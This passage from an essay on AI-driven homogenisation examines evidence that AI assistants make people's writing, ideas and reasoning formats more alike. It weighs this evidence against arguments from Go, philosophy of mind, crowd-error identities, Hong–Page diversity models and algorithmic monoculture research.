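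Indians who used the AI also used a wider vocabulary than Indians who didn't, and the difference in vocabulary range between the two countries disappeared. The Indian and American essays had become more alike, even though each Indian essay had become more varied.

The experiment was small, and its statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. They count nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent observations, although the pairs come from only 118 people and each person's essays appear in dozens of them. A different test is less open to this objection. A program trained to tell Indian essays from American ones was right 90.6% of the time when the essays were written without AI suggestions and 83.5% when they were written with them. For the emails, which rarely mentioned anything obviously Indian or American, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

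The same AI wrote about half the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans', so some convergence was almost inevitable. The experiment did not include a later essay without suggestions, so it can't show whether any participants kept describing Diwali the way the AI did.

### Why different assistants give similar answers

Using different assistants may do little to reduce this convergence, because the assistants may share the same habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. Each model tended to repeat itself, and different models often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long passages in common. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the researchers reported two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

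Schaeffer and colleagues dispute much of this. They repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but only 13.6% to a weaver. The rest compared it to other things, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried. They object that the original study did not compare the models with people, and they show that changing the prompt can make the answers more varied.

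Their critique corrects the description but only partly removes the worry. They accept that the river dominates, and its share was even higher in the original researchers' data, at 90.2%. They also found that some excess similarity remained after a stricter comparison. Another study provides the missing human baseline, at least for standard creativity tests. Dolan reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared 22 chatbots with 102 people and found that the chatbots' answers were significantly more alike.

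The models may also be becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared models from different companies that came out at around the same time. For lists of unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance (1 minus similarity) fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For a broader set of real requests, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

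Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model for each prompt and treated each list of uses as a single text. Newer models may therefore look more alike partly because they write lists of similar length and layout. The researchers suggest next measuring how answers are organised, which would show whether assistants from different companies are converging on the same reasoning formats.

The likeness has several plausible causes. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and a model that learns to predict the next word will produce common continuations more often than rare ones. In their review of homogenisation, Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that later training on people's ratings reduces variety further. Some developers also train models on the output of other models, which Patel and colleagues could not rule out as a cause of the trend.

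Even a moderate tendency to give common answers can make two models agree far more often than two people do. Suppose 40% of people would compare time to a river. Two people chosen at random would both do so in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4). If two models each make the comparison 80% of the time, they will both do so in 64% of cases. A user who asks a second assistant for another perspective may well get the same answer again.

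### Opinions and forms of reasoning

An assistant that favours one side can shift its users' opinions, as the co-writing experiments showed, without making those opinions more alike. Suppose three people rate a policy 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If an assistant moves each rating up by one point, the ratings become 3, 6 and 9 and differ as much as before. If it moves each rating halfway towards 6, they become 4, 5.5 and 7, and the gap between the highest and lowest halves. The average rises in both cases, so researchers also have to report the spread of opinions to show whether users converged.

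There is some reason to expect users to think more alike. Sourati and colleagues' review cites studies in which language models mostly expressed mainstream views. When researchers asked models to answer as members of a particular group, the models sometimes captured the group's average opinion but not the disagreements within it. However, these studies describe the models' answers, and users are free to reject those answers.

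The form of people's reasoning matters most for the internalisation idea, but there is very little evidence about whether it becomes more alike. In a USC Dornsife news release, the review's lead author says that people's "reasoning strategies become homogenized" when the same models mediate them. His research supports a similar claim about style, but nobody has properly tested the claim about reasoning strategies.

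*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) addresses this question more directly than most studies because it codes the structure of arguments. One of its measures is argument depth, the number of inferential steps between a claim and its evidence, scored from 1 to 5. The 6,875 essays consist of 1,375 by students, 1,375 by an AI on the same topics, and three AI revisions of each student essay. The AI made one revision in response to a general request for improvement and another in response to instructions to strengthen the argument's structure.

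This design works well for studying how an AI changes the structure of an essay. But the students had finished writing before the AI became involved, and they wrote nothing afterwards. If the revised essays all had the same depth, that would be a result of the AI's editing, and the students might never have read the revisions.

Measuring convergence in form would not be difficult. Coders could record which form each person used for a decision, and then calculate the chance that two people picked at random had used the same one. To get this figure, they would square each form's share and add up the squares. If 40% of people wrote paragraphs, 30% lists, 20% steps and 10% maps, the chance would be

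0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

If lists rose to 70% and the other three forms fell to 10% each, the chance that two randomly chosen people use the same form would be 0.52. A new form can also make people less alike at first. In a group where everyone writes paragraphs, the chance is 1, and if half of them switch to lists, it falls to 0.5. Something similar happened in Brinkmann and colleagues' network game. Only some players adopted the machines' strategy of accepting early losses, so the populations that had started with machines became more varied in their approach to the game.

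### After the assistant is gone

A few experiments have tested whether people's ideas become varied again once they stop using AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 61 students who did creative tasks every day for a week. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and last days, and about half of them had it on the five days in between. A month later, they all listed uses for a sponge without help.

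While the students had ChatGPT, their answers were more creative than the other group's but also more alike. On the seventh day, most of their advantage in creativity was gone. A month later, their answers were still more alike than the other group's, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33. The two groups had started almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.36.

That would be a remarkable result if it held up, since five days of use would have had an effect lasting several weeks. But it depends on one task with about 30 people in each group, and the comparison of pairs has the same statistical weakness as the one between Indian and American essays. The paper is also inconsistent about the final test. According to the text, there was no difference in creativity, but one of the tables shows significantly higher novelty for the students who had used ChatGPT.

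*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) is more relevant to reasoning formats, because in some conditions the language model acted as a coach and gave people a framework for thinking instead of answers. These people's ideas could remain more alike after they stopped using the model. In the later tests without the model, people who had never used it had more original ideas on average and were better at finding a word that connected several others.

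A shared framework could easily make people's ideas more alike. If a coach teaches everyone to consider an object's material first and then its shape, they will look for ideas in the same places, even for an object the coach never mentioned. But the experiment measured how similar people's ideas were, not how they reached them. Participants might have kept using the framework, or they might have remembered what kind of idea had seemed acceptable earlier.

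De Rooij and Biskjaer also reviewed studies that tested people on new tasks after they had used AI, and found signs that the convergence carried over to those tasks. They call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a small group of studies. It is reasonable to think that some similarity in ideas can persist after people stop using an assistant, but there is no good estimate yet of how much or for how long.

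### Go players

The board game Go provides a longer record of what people do after learning from machines, and at first it seems to contradict convergence. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played moves that broke with long tradition. Strong programs then became freely available, and players began to study with them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites research by Shin and colleagues that found that human games between 2018 and 2021 had far more innovative openings and better moves.

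Access to the programs seems to have caused at least the improvement in quality. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones, and that more novel play was associated with better decisions.

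*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how researchers replayed 300 years of human Go matches with a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. The program chose the same move as the human player increasingly often over that period, and agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public.

These findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. A move is novel if earlier players didn't make it, whereas convergence means that today's players resemble one another more. If a thousand players all adopted an opening that nobody had used before 2016, all their games would count as novel even though the players were playing alike. Neither the rise in novelty nor the growing agreement with the program measures how varied current players are. To measure that, researchers would have to count the different moves that players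 choose in the same position, before and after 2017.

Go is still better evidence of lasting influence than most experiments with assistants, because players study with a program and then compete without it. They also have a strong reason to adopt what works, because every game ends in a win or a loss. But a player can memorise a good opening without understanding it, and two players may make the same move for quite different reasons.

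## Whether a shared way of reasoning is a loss

Nobody regrets that most people learn the same method of long division, so reasoning alike isn't automatically bad. The argument that it would be a loss in the case of AI assistants has four premises, most of which appear somewhere in the review by Sourati and colleagues:

1. Users adopt the assistant's format as their own way of reasoning.
2. The format suits some of their problems badly.
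3. They neither notice the change nor choose it.
4. Groups lose variety that was useful to them.

Together, the first three describe a harm to individuals, who handle some problems worse without having agreed to the change. The fourth is about groups and could be true even if every member reasoned better than before.

### Adoption and fit

The obvious objection to the first premise is that we lack evidence that people keep using an assistant's format when they reason without the assistant. A defender can reply that if people consult an assistant about every important choice, its format shapes those choices whether or not they internalise it. Sourati and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which models favour the most common patterns in human writing, and users then adopt those patterns when they express themselves and communicate with other people.

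This reply makes the premise more plausible but the harm less serious. People who only borrow a format can stop using it, and a group of them could regain its variety of reasoning fairly quickly.

People from different cultures sometimes organise the same facts differently, so one layout may not suit them all. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. A table with columns for class, diet and size would suit grouping by category, but it would have no obvious place to show that two species depend on each other, which might be what a forest manager most needs to know.

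Every reasoning format leaves something out, and so does reasoning without one. Most people get the mammogram problem wrong when its figures are given as percentages, but more get it right when they are given as counts. If every doctor switched to counts, losing the variety of wrong answers would not hurt patients. Users who dislike lists can also ask for another format.

But she would first have to realise that the list was serving her badly, and people's preferences are a poor guide to that. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people solving verbal puzzles preferred text, although argument maps helped them more. So the second premise is true of any format, but it shows a loss only if people use a worse format than they would otherwise have used. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

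### Scores and the feeling of clarity

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described how a simple format could mislead people who are happy with it. In *Value Capture* (2024), he considers people whose values are rich and hard to put into words. They enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their decisions. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about the number of steps, or joins a social network to talk to people and ends up chasing likes. Because such measures have to work for many people, they are unlikely to fit any one person's life closely.

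The nurse's percentage could have this effect. "There is a 70% chance that you will be glad you moved" is about gladness, but she might believe that she ought to stay near her father even if it doesn't make her glad. If she asked for such a figure before every big decision and always chose the option with the highest figure, she would have made gladness her goal without deciding to. A list of points could do the same if she came to care about the total instead of the things she had given points to.

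But simple measures are often useful. A step count gets some people to walk more, and a hospital needs a common pain scale so that the night staff can understand the day staff's notes. People can also use a measure without adopting it as a goal. In Nguyen's examples, people see the same number repeatedly, often in public and with rewards attached, whereas the nurse sees her 70% once, in private. An assistant that gave her a daily score for health or productivity would be more likely to cause value capture than one that occasionally estimated a probability.

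If many people adopted the same measure, a group might also lose useful disagreement about which results are good. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* presents a model in which scientists with different standards can, under certain conditions, reach more satisfying results than scientists who share the same standards.

Nguyen's other account, in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), is about when people stop thinking. Nobody can investigate a question forever, so people need a sign that they have done enough, and one such sign is the feeling that everything makes sense. Anything that produces this feeling without real understanding can make them stop too early. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything at once, and the neat numbers that bureaucracies use. After reading five tidy bullet points, the nurse might feel that she had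 considered everything relevant to her decision and never wonder whether her brother could help with their father.

Real understanding also feels clear. Larkin and Simon's pulley diagram makes the problem clearer because it puts the necessary facts side by side, and a student would be wrong to distrust it for that. Nguyen recommends being wary of ideas that are suspiciously satisfying, but a good explanation can also be very satisfying.

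Nguyen's account is at least testable. Researchers could give people the same facts in a tidy list or in rough paragraphs, tell them that more information was available, and record when they stopped looking. If the people with lists stopped sooner and made worse decisions, Nguyen's worry would apply to formats. Existing experiments mostly measure trust and accuracy rather than how long people search, and people might trust a tidy answer more yet search just as long.

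### School, statistics and the courts

The third premise is that people neither notice nor choose the change. But societies already train people to think in set forms, often without asking them. Schoolchildren learn to show their working, science students to compare a p-value with 0.05, and law students to state a rule and apply it to the facts. If that training is acceptable, a critic of assistants has to explain what makes their influence different.

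It isn't obvious that people consent more freely to the older institutions than to an assistant. Children can't refuse school, and defendants can't choose the rules of their trial, whereas most adults can decide whether to use an assistant. But agreeing to take advice isn't the same as agreeing to acquire a habit. A law student knows that her course will teach her to think like a lawyer, while the nurse only wanted help with a job offer.

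Schools and courts differ more clearly from an AI assistant in how open they are to public criticism. Parents and politicians argue about the curriculum, courts publish their reasons, and losing parties can appeal, but a company can change an assistant's usual layout overnight without explaining why. Criticism doesn't guarantee reform, though. Statisticians objected to mechanical use of the 0.05 significance threshold for decades, and the American Statistical Association warned against it in 2016, yet many researchers still use it that way.

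Relying on one system can also make its faults easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make this point about algorithms that rank job applicants. Investigators can trace discrimination to a single ranking when every employer uses the same algorithm, whereas when each uses a different one, the outcome depends on how they all interact. Likewise, if researchers found that a common layout led people to overlook something, the assistant's developer could change the layout for millions of users at once.

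A greater concern is that a few companies provide most of the popular assistants, and their models often give similar answers. A shared curriculum leaves more room for variety because thousands of teachers interpret it in their own ways.

An assistant's format is much easier to opt out of than a school's, because a user can type "no lists, please" while a pupil has to show her working. This is a strong reply to the charge that assistants undermine people's autonomy, at least for users who have noticed the format. As Pea observed, people stop noticing familiar tools. Developers could remind users that they have a choice by occasionally offering the same answer in two forms.

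The courts also show that a shared format need not produce agreement, because the procedure both sides follow requires them to argue for opposite conclusions. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that if many legal decision-makers relied on one accurate algorithm, useful alternative interpretations could be overlooked. That danger comes from sharing an answer, not a format, since lawyers already set out their arguments in much the same way and still disagree about what the law means.

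### Thinking with outside structures

A more radical reply is that people have no purely private way of reasoning for assistants to spoil. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he uses it as other people use their memories. Clark applied this view to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that humans naturally build thinking systems that combine the brain with outside resources.

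On this view, testing the nurse without her assistant is a bit like testing a mathematician without paper. A low score would show how much she relies on the assistant, but not that she has become worse at thinking under her usual conditions.

In *Interaction, External Representation and Sense Making*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh gives reasons to take outside structures seriously even if they aren't literally part of the mind. He considers people trying to understand a sentence about the median of a right-angled triangle. Most of them reach for a pencil, although a drawing adds no information that they couldn't in principle work out from the sentence. Kirsh argues that putting things on paper does more than save memory, because people can measure a line, group related statements together, and point to the same thing while they discuss it. A shared format might therefore help a group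 disagree productively, since two nurses looking at the same argument map can say exactly which claim they dispute.

But Kirsh's examples mostly involve people making or rearranging a representation, as Otto does when he writes in his notebook. The nurse receives hers ready-made from a company that can change how it works. Clark and Chalmers suggest that an outside resource counts as part of the mind partly because its user accepts its contents more or less automatically, but when an assistant is wrong, accepting its answer automatically is very close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

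Clark's argument also offers little reassurance about groups. If thinking includes the assistant, then millions of people who use the same one share part of their thinking. Any harm to their collective decisions would be the same whether or not philosophers count the assistant as part of the mind.

### When a crowd's mistakes cancel

Groups can benefit from disagreement because people's mistakes may cancel out. Suppose four managers estimate how many patients will visit a clinic next week, and the clinic plans for the average of their estimates. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, proves an identity that covers this case. The squared error of the average equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the estimates:

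(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)²

Here sᵢ is person i's estimate, c is the average estimate, θ is the true number and n is the number of people. In the invented figures below, the true number is 100. The managers first use their own methods and then try two shared formats.

| Method | Estimates | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
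| Their own methods | 60, 90, 120, 150 | 1,150 | 1,125 | 25 |
| Shared format A | 105, 110, 115, 120 | 187.5 | 31.25 | 156.25 |
| Shared format B | 96, 98, 102, 106 | 15 | 14.75 | 0.25 |

With their own methods, the managers make large errors in both directions, and their average of 105 is quite good. Format A might have them all start from a busy week, so they all guess too high. Their individual estimates are much better overall, but their average worsens to 112.5. This is because the average squared error falls by 962.5 while the variance falls by 1,093.75, so the loss of variety outweighs the gain in individual accuracy. Format B also brings the estimates much closer together, but they fall on both sides of the truth, and both the individual estimates and the average improve.

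The identity is true for any set of numbers, which makes it easy to misuse. Romaniega points out that both terms on the right depend on the same estimates, so we can't assume that the average error will stay the same when the variance increases. Guesses of 200, 300, 400 and 500 vary widely but are no use to the clinic. In one of Romaniega's examples, the variance more than triples and the crowd's squared error becomes over forty times larger.

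The fourth premise is most relevant to groups that turn many judgments into one, such as committees, forecasting panels and electorates. If the four managers run separate clinics and each plans around her own estimate, nobody combines the estimates, and format A is a big improvement. The same goes for four nurses deciding about their own jobs.

### Getting stuck in the same place

People in groups also solve problems by building on one another's work, and here variety in methods may matter more than variety in estimates. Hong and Page tested this in a computer simulation (*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, 2004). They placed 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver tries to reach a high value using three step lengths. For example, a solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks the point one ahead and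 moves there if its value is higher, then tries four ahead, then eleven, and repeats this until none of the steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck.

With step lengths from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible solvers. Hong and Page compared the ten that did best alone with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the group of best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, and the random group 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. The random group's advantage shrank when the groups had twenty members, because the larger group of top solvers was more varied.

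Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the result. They assume that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that some solver can improve any solution that isn't the best, and that one solver is better on average than all the rest. Under these assumptions, there are group sizes at which a random group will beat an equally large group of the best performers.

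The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, found an error in the theorem and argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. The formal version of the third assumption requires only that somebody can move to a *different* solution. If two solutions are equally good, the group may be unable to improve on either, so the theorem must also assume that no two solutions tie.

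To show why the corrected theorem is trivial, Thompson imagines choosing among six solvers by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly select every solver at least once, so this random group can always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will select the top solver well over fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that one solver, and fifty copies can do no more than one. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers working together with one solver working alone. She objects that it doesn't apply to hiring, since employers can't clone applicants.

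Cloning is a less far-fetched assumption for AI, because fifty people who copy the same assistant's answer are a bit like fifty copies of one solver. But they would still need a colleague who could improve on that answer, and the theorem simply assumes that one exists.

Thompson's critics have defended the theorem. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Page found the error easy to repair and that Daniel Kuehn thought Thompson's other points did little damage to political theorists' use of the theorem. Romaniega rejects Kuehn's suggestion of a tie-breaking rule, because choosing between two equally good solutions doesn't help a group that can't get from either of them to the best one. The theorem works if someone can always make a real improvement, but he argues that this is an assumption about ability, not diversity.

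The simulation has held up better. Thompson reproduced it but thought it showed the benefits of randomness, because groups she built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random group. Grim and colleagues reply that other diverse groups regularly beat random ones. In their version, nine random solvers beat the nine best in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

Because the values around the ring in Hong and Page's models are random, a solver that does well on one ring has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, skill carried over, and groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

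Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, keeps a more modest idea, which he calls baton-passing. One person takes a problem as far as she can, and someone who thinks differently takes it further. If everyone on a ward discusses a difficult discharge with pro-con lists and gets stuck, a colleague who asks what would have to change for the patient to go home safely might help them make progress. This is a good reason to want some variety on a team, but it doesn't show that more variety is always better, and Sourati and colleagues rely too heavily on Hong and Page as support for the value of diverse thinking.

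Even if one format is the best available, a group may do better if not everyone adopts it at once. In *Better than best*, Wu (2024) simulated people who could copy one another while working on a complex problem. Groups whose members always copied the best solution they knew of could do worse than groups whose members picked at random from the solutions better than their own.

### One ranking for every employer

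People who share an assistant may also share its mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that relying on the same system can make everyone worse off, even if that system is more accurate than the people it replaces.

Each hospital needs one manager, and there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. Each hospital has its own panel, which ranks the best candidate first 60% of the time. Otherwise, it is equally likely to put either of the others first, and it always orders the remaining two at random. A shared computer program works in the same way but ranks the best candidate first 70% of the time. The hospitals choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

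| What the hospitals use | Average value of each hospital's hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own panels | 5.80 |
| Only one uses the program | 6.29 with the program, 5.54 with the panel |
| Both use the program | 5.69 |

Each hospital does better by using the program, whatever the other does. But when both use it, they hire worse managers than they would have with their own, less accurate panels. If the first hospital to choose overlooks the best candidate, a second hospital with its own panel makes a new ranking and hires her 70% of the time. With the shared program, the second hospital has to use the same faulty ranking and hires her only half the time.

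Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the result for a wide class of rankings, provided two conditions are met. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's top candidate must still be better, on average, than its runner-up. Second, a firm that chooses after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate.

However, the trap in the hospital example exists only if the program is right between about 67% and 76% of the time. Below that range, one of the hospitals would do better to keep its panel, and above it, both would gain from sharing the program. Sourati and colleagues go too far when they cite this research to claim that convergence on "even optimal algorithms" can reduce the quality of decisions, because in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a perfect ranking used by everyone gives the best possible result.

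Later research is also less pessimistic. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms use a shared ranking strategically instead of just following it, for example by not all interviewing the same people.

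Raghavan himself now thinks that critics have exaggerated the problem. Hedden and Raghavan reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work, because the number of people without a job stays the same if the number of jobs does. They accept that separate judgments can bring in more information, but argue that a single system could combine the rankings of several algorithms and do at least as well as employers using them separately. They are unsure whether this would be practical.

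All these models concern a shared ranking, which is an answer rather than a format. Two nurses can fill in the same two columns with different reasons, weight them differently and reach opposite decisions. A shared format leads people to the same mistake only if it steers them all in the same direction, as format A did, or leaves out the same thing for everyone. A standard handover form with no space for the patient's own worries could lead staff on every ward in the country to overlook them.

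Hedden and Raghavan's solution could work for formats too. An assistant could analyse a decision in several independent ways and show where the results differed. Its developers would probably have to build in that variety deliberately. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often fails to produce such diversity. A simpler option is for the four managers to write down their own estimates before any of them opens the assistant.
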